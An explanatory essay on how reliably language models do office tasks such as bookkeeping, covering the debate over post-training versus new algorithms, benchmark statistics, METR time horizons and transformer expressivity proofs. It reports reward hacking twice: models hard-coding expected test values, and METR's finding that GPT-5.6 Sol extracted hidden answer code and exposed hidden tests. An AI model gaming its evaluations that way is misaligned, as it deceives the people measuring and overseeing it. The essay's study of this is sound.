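# Tasks that language models still do unreliably, and whether post-training, fine-tuning and scaffolds can make up for it

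## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. These models write working software and pass professional exams, but they still fail at work that an office junior picks up in a few weeks. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) report in *APEX-Accounting* that GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accountancy exams in 2023. Three years later, they gave nine newer models ordinary bookkeeping jobs, with eight attempts at each job. The most consistent model got all eight attempts fully right on 2.6% of the jobs.

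Researchers disagree about what it would take to close that gap. Some think the remaining failures come from how these models learn, so only a new learning algorithm will remove them. Others expect task-specific training, plus software wrapped around the model, to make up for the failures one by one. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), stated the second view in its boldest form in May 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Patel has since been the most persistent critic of that view.

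### Making and using a model

A model consists mostly of numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the larger ones. Engineers call these numbers weights, and training sets them.

Training starts with text prediction. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow. Bricken gave 50,000 as a round figure for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow, so a probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6 and a probability of 50% gives 0.7. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, a procedure called gradient descent, and repeats these steps on text from a good part of the internet.

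Post-training is all the training after this first round. In fine-tuning, the model learns to predict worked examples of the desired output, usually from one domain. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts instead. In an early version, people compared pairs of answers, which brought models closer to what people wanted but did not necessarily make them better at hard problems. Douglas remarked that people are rather bad judges of answers and are biased by length.

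The dispute centres on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program or marking scheme scores the attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer might check whether code passes its tests or whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. This gives the model little feedback, since a long attempt may receive only one score at the very end. The model also has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. The scorer has to be hard to fool as well. Douglas mentioned models that worked out what a test was checking and hard-coded the expected value.

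After training, the weights stop changing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes them as "frozen in time". A model in use can take in new information only through its context window, the text it can read at one time, which holds the instructions, any documents and the work so far. Models do get better at a task by using the text in that window, which researchers call in-context learning, but the gain is temporary. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the weights and the context window as two very large memories with no pathway between them.

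Information that must outlast the context window therefore has to be stored elsewhere, and storing it is one job of a scaffold, also called a harness. AISafety.info defines scaffolding as code built around a model to add to its capabilities, excluding methods such as fine-tuning that alter the model itself. A scaffold can supply tools, a plan, repeated attempts, checks or a notepad. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), for example, a model plays the finance chief of a simulated company. Its conversation history resets every month, and only its notepad carries over. The five latest notes appear automatically, and the model can search for the rest.

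Language models can keep notes and still fail to act on them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) put models in charge of buying for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning they started with a fresh context and a file of their own notes. In 107 of 136 audited cases, the models stocked less than 60% of what they needed according to their own written forecasts.

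### A set of books to close

The monthly closing of a small firm's accounts is a convenient test case because it is routine, mostly has a right answer, and recurs. Suppose a firm has a dozen staff and one bookkeeper. At the end of March, she enters the last bills and invoices, checks the ledger against the bank statement, and tracks down the cause of any difference. An electrician worked in March but will not send his $600 bill until April, so she books an accrual, an entry that puts the cost in the month it belongs to. She records a month's wear on the van as an expense. Then she compares the totals with the budget, explains the differences, and passes the entries to someone else for approval.

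Benchek and colleagues sort this kind of work into four types: data entry, reconciliation, schedules and accruals, and variance analysis. Large companies divide it further. The catalogue of software agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) has separate entries for calculating accruals, running depreciation, clearing open items and reviewing account balances.

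A scaffold for the close would give the model access to the ledger, the bank file and the inbox, and would keep it away from tasks it does badly. *AccountAgent* (2026), for example, looks up the accounting standards instead of relying on the model's weights, and hands every calculation to deterministic software so that the model cannot make up a figure. Its access rules stop any single role from both recording and approving a transaction. Benchek and colleagues compared a simple loop of model and tools with a harness modelled on the in-house one at Ramp, a finance-software company, and the harness scored 1.2 percentage points higher on average. Both had the same 91 working tools, so the comparison measures the effect of refining a scaffold, not the effect of having one.

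To fine-tune a model, the firm, or more likely a vendor with many such clients, would collect the bills and statements from past closes and pair them with the entries the bookkeeper made. Further training makes the model more likely to produce those entries. It learns the firm's habits, such as which account to use for the van's fuel. It may also learn the bookkeeper's habitual mistakes, and the training data includes nothing later than the last example.

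Reinforcement learning (RL) needs an environment in which the model can practise. For accounting, this can be a fictional company with a ledger, invoices and planted errors, plus a scorer that checks the finished books. The model closes the books thousands of times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Benchek and colleagues built their companies to test models, not train them, but the parts are much the same, so their project shows roughly how much work an environment takes. Each company's records are frozen at a month-end and come with a register of deliberate contradictions. Each task has an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria. The full set has 160 tasks from ten companies and took 42 accounting experts to make, with about 14 working on each company.

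Now suppose that in April the owner mentions in passing that half the van lease is private. The bookkeeper will still know this in May, and probably for good. A model's weights don't change during the conversation, and by May the context window that held the remark is gone. The scaffold can save the fact in a note, which helps if a later run acts on it. The model might also learn the fact in the next round of fine-tuning. Much of the dispute is about whether patches like these can together match what the bookkeeper does.

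Some failures in the monthly close don't involve memory between months, because everything the model needed came up within a single task. *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, from Mercor, the company that built the test, describes a model that spots a discrepancy early in a task and then omits or contradicts it in the final journal entry.

### The claim and its denial

Bricken would expect white-collar work to be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely and the models' abilities stayed as uneven as they are. He argued that the work is so valuable, and data on it so easy to collect, that this would happen even if people had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed. He thought existing algorithms were sufficient for white-collar work given enough of the right kinds of data, and that the cost of collecting the data was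 trivial compared with the salaries at stake.

This is a claim about what would be enough. Neither man predicted a stall, and Douglas said that algorithmic progress was going well. They also didn't claim that models learn the way people do, and Douglas granted that there was no evidence that models could learn from as little experience. His confidence came from reinforcement learning, which he thought could deliver expert reliability given the right feedback. By his own account, it had conclusively done so only in competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answer. Extending that result to the rest of office work is an extrapolation. When asked what data he had in mind, he talked about training on recordings of people's screens at work, and then on long tasks whose outcome is easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and people like it.

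He also complained that tax work had no equivalent of SWE-bench, a standard test of software repair. Bookkeeping now has a rough equivalent in APEX-Accounting, on which the best model met 56.4% of the marking criteria. That score doesn't refute Douglas, because his claim is about models deliberately taught the task.

In June 2025 Patel (2025) took up the same thought experiment and reached a very different figure. He wrote that if progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, and that more data would change little as long as models could not learn on the job. He based this on his own experience. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and rated the results five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs,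 but the improvement was gone by the next session. He therefore still employed a person. He compared working with models this way to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of notes.

The 25% is a considered guess, with no calculation behind it. It also refers to jobs, whereas Bricken was talking about tasks, and Patel readily accepted that many tasks would be automated. If the model takes over data entry and most of the reconciliation, the firm may still want someone who knows about the van. This difference in units explains some of the gap between the two positions, but the rest is real disagreement. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the companies selling environments that teach models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. Bricken had treated training models on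 specific skills in this way as affordable. Patel saw the need for it as a symptom of the problem, since people do not rehearse every piece of software they might use. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel still held that models passing written notes from session to session could not do whole jobs as competently as people.

The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought Patel had barely tried. He argued that a hundred hours is very little compared with what an employer puts into a new recruit, and that if a few paragraphs of Patel's prose improved the model's suggestions, Patel could start every session with a set of good examples. This seems a fair objection to the evidence from the podcast, but it works less well for the van lease, where nobody knows in advance which remark will matter. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood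 Research, replied beneath Patel's essay that people on the job probably learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He said models are worse at judging their own work and gain less from each adjustment, but he regarded these as differences of degree. He still shared Patel's doubt that office work would be automated on a massive scale without further progress.

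There are several diagnoses of what models are missing. Patel's is continual learning, or learning on the job, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with him. Sutskever also told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is close to a complaint about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants systems with a model of cause and effect that can predict what an action will lead to. Others stress sustained work over long tasks, where even the leading models are often unreliable, according to Transformer. Another candidate is judgement on tasks that can't be scored. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts very strong results on software jobs that are easy to check, but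 there is no such check for whether an essay is good.

### What counts as an algorithmic advance

Whether current algorithms suffice depends on what would count as a new one. A usable definition is that an algorithmic advance changes the architecture or the learning rule in a way that gives an ability that more data, compute or surrounding software would not. A workaround is a scaffold, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that targets a particular weakness and leaves the underlying learning algorithm unchanged. Without some such distinction, optimists could defend their position by calling every later breakthrough engineering, and sceptics could defend theirs by calling every improved training recipe a new algorithm.

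Douglas was talking about the algorithms of May 2025, and the labs have kept developing new ones since. If a model closes the books perfectly next year, that alone will not prove him right, because the success may come from a method that did not exist when he spoke.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is hard to classify because it is now a popular workaround but was a new discovery quite recently. Patel lists it among algorithmic innovations. He observes that training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Zvi thinks OpenAI spent most of that time coming up with the idea and committing to it, and about four months making it work. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has called it a "magic trick" that removed a limit people had thought was real.

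On the other side, Bricken pointed out that text prediction and reinforcement learning both adjust the weights by gradient descent and differ in the signal they use. Patel put a stronger objection to his guests, citing a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University in which a model without reinforcement learning, given enough tries, answered questions as well as one that had it. If that holds generally, reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent but adds no ability, so it was never an advance under the definition above. Douglas replied that the experiments used smaller open models and, he suspected, little computing power. He added that reinforcement learning had taught earlier game-playing systems things about Go and chess that no human knew. Only experiments can settle whether an ability is new.

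It helps to separate inventing the method from reusing it when judging a claim about a given task. A claim in 2023 that existing algorithms were enough would have been true only if this method had already been available, and it was not available then, though it was by May 2025. Building another environment, for accruals or anything else, is a workaround because it applies a known procedure to new material. If the bookkeeping environment fails to produce a competent bookkeeper and a different learning rule succeeds with the same material, that rule is an advance.

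Longer context windows also make it hard to tell an advance from added compute and data. In the standard design, the model compares every token in the window with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million, ten times the text, takes a hundred times as many comparisons. A lab can handle this with more chips and more long documents to train on, which isn't an advance. It can also redesign the mechanism so that the work grows more slowly. The redesign meets the definition of an advance if it allows lengths that no realistic budget would have reached and the model can use what it finds there. A customer who sees only the advertised length can't tell which the lab did.

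Plain scaffolding is a third way to get what looks like a longer context window. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, condenses a long session into a summary and continues from there. Patel found that it would then undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Zvi's remedy was to write the reason into the code as a comment, so that the model would read it again, though he did not yet know whether that worked.

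Which of these is available makes a practical difference to the small firm. A context window that held the whole year's ledger and correspondence would include the owner's exact remark about the van, even if nobody had thought it worth noting. That would provide much of what Patel says is missing without changing the weights, though the model might still fail to use the remark when it mattered. Patel points out that in-context learning was not "solved" when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and that comprehension and context length have both had to improve gradually since. He expects continual learning to arrive gradually too, with early versions that only partly deserve the name.

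## Measuring whether a model does a task reliably

A vendor's claim that its model can reconcile a bank account means little without evidence of how often the model succeeds and under what conditions. A small firm can measure this itself by defining the task, running it many times under varied conditions, calculating the success rate and its margin of error, and comparing the result with the rate the job needs.

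To define the task, the tester writes down the inputs, the tools the model may use and what counts as success. For the March reconciliation, success might mean that the model explains every difference between the ledger and the bank statement and changes no entry that was already right. The tester should decide before seeing any results how strict to be, for example whether one unexplained difference of $12 counts as a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable scores in advance too.

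Tests need to repeat each task because a model can do the same job differently each time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next token. The results still varied, which they attributed to causes such as hardware rounding and server load. They also tried five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed names and data formats in the tools. The firm might see similar changes if the owner asked for "the bank rec" or the bank moved the date column in its export.

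The success rate needs a margin of error, and with few runs the margin is wide. If the model gets 8 out of 10 reconciliations right, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it is about 71% to 87%. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Those figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task are usually not independent evidence about other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed tests of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. If task length alone had determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Twenty runs on March's books are therefore probably weaker evidence about the job than one run on each of twenty different months' books.

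The success rate a job needs depends on who catches the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. Suppose the firm has 300 bills a month and the model enters all but nine (97%) correctly. If the model can mark thirty entries as doubtful and the nine are among them, the bookkeeper only has to check those thirty. Otherwise she has to check all 300. Rabanser and colleagues tested how well models can judge their own work by asking them after each task how confident they were. In recent models, average confidence had come closer to the actual success rate. Models had also generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but not noticeably better on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks.

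### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures that have similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, while its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Pass@k is the right measure when something can easily pick out the good attempt, as a test suite can for some programs. The Tsinghua result on reinforcement learning that Patel cited is about pass@k. Two models can have the same pass@k even when one is far more dependable. The firm can submit only one set of accounts to the tax office, so it should care about pass^k. The 2.6% on APEX-Accounting was a pass^8 figure.

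Two models with the same average success rate can have different pass@5 and pass^5 scores. For example, one model might have an 80% chance of solving each task, while another always solves four tasks in five and never solves the remaining one. The second model's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%. It is also much easier to use, because a firm can give it the tasks it always solves and do the rest itself.

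A tester can estimate pass^2 by counting the pairs of runs in which both succeeded. If four runs out of five succeeded, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the pair count for this reason.

Agents have improved less in consistency than in accuracy, according to Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models' overall reliability scores rose moderately on 26 airline customer-service tasks and barely on 165 general-assistant tasks. Models handled tool failures well but often did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

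The study deliberately scores reliability separately from success, computing (2p − 1)² for each task with success rate p. A model that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does a model that fails all five times. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0, even though it has become more useful. The reliability score can stay nearly flat while the number of tasks done correctly rises a lot, but a flat score does suggest that much of the new ability is inconsistent. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

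### Forty steps at 99%

Errors add up over the steps of the monthly close. Suppose the close takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. At 95% per step it falls to 13%, and at 99.9% it rises to 96%. For the whole close to succeed 99% of the time, the model could make no more than about one error per 4,000 steps.

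Both assumptions can fail. Bookkeeping has built-in checks, such as reconciliations that do not balance when something is wrong. If half the errors are caught and fixed, the effective error rate per step is 0.5% and the chance of a clean close rises to 82%. Errors may also come in clusters. If the model misreads one supplier's invoice layout, it may enter every bill from that supplier wrongly and everything else correctly. In the extreme case, the average per step is still 99%, but all the errors fall in one close out of a hundred and the other 99 are clean. If an early mistake makes later ones more likely, the 99% measured on isolated steps overstates the model's reliability over the whole job.

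So the 67% is only a baseline. The firm learns more by testing complete closes, counting how many come out right, and looking for the steps where the others went wrong.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements of how models perform on longer tasks come from METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

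METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it falls back on expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The model then attempts each task about six times, in a scaffold that gives it tools. METR fits a curve to the results:

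success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and 25% on a six-hour one. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR resamples the data many times to measure the uncertainty in its horizon estimates, which can be large. It put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

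A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can keep running. It applies to self-contained tasks that a newcomer could start without background knowledge. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of the bookkeeper's work, which draws on what she knows about the firm and which METR has not tested. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

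Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose with the time a task takes humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

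### A constant rate of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without explaining it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation, which is that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

success = 2^(−t/h)

As in the forty-step example, if a task is a chain of small subtasks and failing one fails the whole task, the probabilities of success multiply. At 99% per step, the half-life is about 69 steps, and a chain of 40 steps succeeds 2^(−40/69) of the time, which is again 67%. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

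The formula converts a 50% horizon, h, into a horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, the ratio is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32h. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of h, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord checked this against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The measured ratio is 0.25, which is close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

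Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, fits Ord's formula much less well. On the original task suite, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.09. The formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%. For a 27-minute task, it predicts 94% success where METR's curve gives 80%, so the model failed about three times as often as predicted on fairly short tasks.

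Some of the gap comes from curve fitting. METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026) describes a mistake, corrected that March, that had made all its curves slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the human times also distort the curve. These problems don't seem large enough to explain the whole gap, though. With the mistake corrected, METR's figures for Opus 4.6 still give a ratio of about 0.10. Requiring the same steepness for every model, which predicted unseen results best, raises it to about 0.19.

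A second explanation, which Ord himself raised in a footnote, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, a model might have a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 1 hour 42 minutes and its 80% horizon about 14½ minutes, a ratio of 0.14. The model's average success rate would not follow the constant-rate formula even though its success rate on each task does.

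Or the failure rate may really fall as a task goes on, for instance because a model is most likely to fail before it has understood the problem. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows for this, success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is lower. He found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose κ was similar to that of other models.

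Zhao shows that both of them inferred too much from the curve, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, four successes on it are as likely as one success on a task four times as long, because 2^(−t/h) to the fourth power is 2^(−4t/h). This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for the average across tasks, provided the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for one, and shorter still if failure rates fall during a task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

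That suggests that failure rates rise during a task, as they would if errors compounded. Zhao's tests found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the tests favoured a rising rate, but on the newer suite this result disappeared when he kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. His assumptions, including that runs are independent, can't be checked with these data. Longer tasks may also be harder for models than the human times suggest. Separating these possibilities would require testing models on the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite does not include. The firm could do this quite easily by giving the model the same ledger with 50, 100 and 200 transactions.

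At very high reliability, the estimated horizon depends more on the choice of curve than on the measurements. If Opus 4.5's two measured horizons are taken at face value, Ord's original formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve, drawn through both points, gives about seven seconds. Ord now calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. A firm that needs 99% reliability has to measure it on its own task.

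### Where the measurements run out

Estimates of long time horizons have also become less reliable. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and strong models fail so few of them that there is little data for estimating their limits. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. METR described the suite as nearly saturated in a February progress report (METR, 2026). In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

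The next difficulty was cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. Counting these attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), since several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

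METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. The 11.3-hour figure is the most defensible of the three for measuring how often the model does the work as instructed. But it may understate what the model could do without cheating, because a run that ended in an exploit doesn't show whether an honest attempt would have succeeded. A bookkeeping test can go wrong in the same way. If the model finds the scorer's list of planted errors and corrects exactly those, the books will be perfect, but the firm still won't know how well the model would do April's books.

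## Telling a limit of the algorithm from a gap in training

A failure rate doesn't explain why a model fails, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose a model reconciling a firm's March accounts repeatedly fails to trace a $270 difference to a $520 bill that someone entered as $250. The model may have answered too quickly, lacked a tool for matching amounts, or had too little training on this kind of search. Or this kind of program may be unable to do such work at all, and only then would the firm have to wait for a new algorithm.

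The first post in the series *General Reasoning in LLMs*, from June 2024, divided the problem into three questions: whether the apparent limitation is real, whether larger models will overcome it if so, and whether scaffolds and tools can make up for it if they don't. Progress would need a breakthrough only if the limitation was real and neither scale nor scaffolds could overcome it. Some of the best evidence for a real limitation came from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The best model score up to then was 57.6% on the ordinary puzzle, but no more than 4.3% when researchers disguised it by renaming its objects and actions.

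The author moved a long way towards the optimists that November, in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, had solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The author had given the current architecture, with scaffolds and tools, a 65% chance of managing original AI research, and now raised that to 80%. A later note introducing the series says there is "no fundamental architectural limitation" on the way to human-level AI. It gives language models an 80% chance of doing most cognitive tasks as well as most people, if progress continues as expected.

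These are one person's estimates. The Blocksworld result is strong evidence against an absolute limit but weaker evidence of a dependable skill. The plain and disguised puzzles have the same logic, so a solver that relied on the logic alone would do equally well on both.

### Tests to run on a failing task

A firm can turn the three questions into tests of its own task. The easiest test is to raise the model's reasoning budget or ask it to write out every step. If the model then finds the $270, its weights were good enough and it had been answering with too little reasoning. If it still fails, it may be making mistakes on individual steps, or it may lack a fact or method that more reasoning won't supply.

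Next, the firm can add a tool, such as a script that lists every amount found only in the ledger or only on the bank statement. If the failure disappears, the firm has a workaround, which may be all it needs, but it has learned little about the algorithm because the script did the part that the model was bad at. If the failure persists, the firm learns that arithmetic was not the only problem. The model may not have run the script, or may have given it the wrong column.

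The firm can check whether the model understood the task by putting a few solved reconciliations in the context window. If the examples help, the model already had the ability and the instructions were incomplete. If they don't, the firm can conclude very little, since models may also be poor at learning from examples.

Task-specific training gives a clearer answer if the firm tests the trained model on two sets of problems, one similar to the training examples and one with larger or differently arranged problems. Success on both means the original model had a gap in its training. Success only on the familiar set means the trained model learned the cases without learning the procedure. Failure on both could reflect a limit of the algorithm or a bad training recipe.

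The last test is to try the next model on fresh problems, since the old problems may be in its training data. If it succeeds, the earlier failure was not a limit of the whole class of models. It could still have been a limit of the older training methods, because the new model may be trained differently, as o1-preview was.

One success in such a test refutes the claim that an architecture can't do something, but no number of failures can confirm it, because a better prompt or training recipe might still work. Establishing a limit requires a proof, which applies only where its assumptions hold.

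### How much a model can work out before it answers

The best-established limit of this kind concerns models that answer immediately. Suppose five drawers hold one file each, and a list gives 1,000 instructions such as "swap the files in drawers 2 and 5". Following the list in order takes 1,000 steps to find the final arrangement. A shortcut is to combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, and each doubling of the list adds one round.

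A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, passes the text through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. A longer text gives each layer more to do in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. So if the list is long enough, the merging needs more rounds than the model has layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) states the limit formally. A transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which is roughly what a circuit of fixed depth can compute, however wide it is. The drawer problem is outside TC⁰ if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

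Writing down intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, lifts the bound. Each new token gets its own pass through all the layers, and the model can read what it has already written. If it writes out the arrangement after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap. For an input of length n and t(n) written steps, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

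where the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. TIME(t) means the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) means those that some transformer solves with t written steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can handle the drawers and every other problem that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states. A polynomial number of steps covers exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

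*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) likewise proves that a transformer that writes out T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to the overview in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise the attention mechanism and slightly alter how the layers normalise their inputs. Haotian Ye, who worked on a similar proof, made the same caveat about training in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (January 2025). The article also reports a proof that transformers with many layers can't solve certain problems that require combining facts. Binghui Peng, who worked on that proof, explained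 that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that one can then make the problems harder again. A small firm's ledger doesn't grow without limit, so this is no reason to think that a model can't close the firm's books. The theory does give the firm a good reason to let the model write out its working.

### Multiplication as a test case

Researchers have used multiplication to argue about the limits of language models for years, partly because anyone can check the answer. Predictions of such limits have often been wrong. In the comments on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, its author recalls a claim that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

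Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had much better evidence in *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data, but got 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a size it had not seen.

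Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on problems with the full working written out. It did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it had trained on but still failed on larger ones. Training for 60 passes over the data, at a cost of $50,000, didn't fix this. They concluded that models match fragments of calculations they have seen before, and that transformers might be inherently limited at such tasks.

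Their experiments show convincingly that this training did not teach GPT-3 the procedure, but they are weaker evidence of a limit in the architecture. Multiplying two numbers is known to be in TC⁰, so the bound on answering without written steps doesn't rule it out. Later work suggests that the problem is the training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a transformer that had learned to multiply through a different training method, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them. The model had learned to connect the right digits with each other, even when they were far apart. According to the paper, standard training fails because gradient descent on next-token prediction doesn't encourage a model to find those connections.

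*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires a model to relate distant digits only because of how the calculation is laid out. In long multiplication as taught at school, each step uses two digits and a carry. The two diagnoses call for different changes, but under either, a neural network could learn to multiply with the right training or layout.

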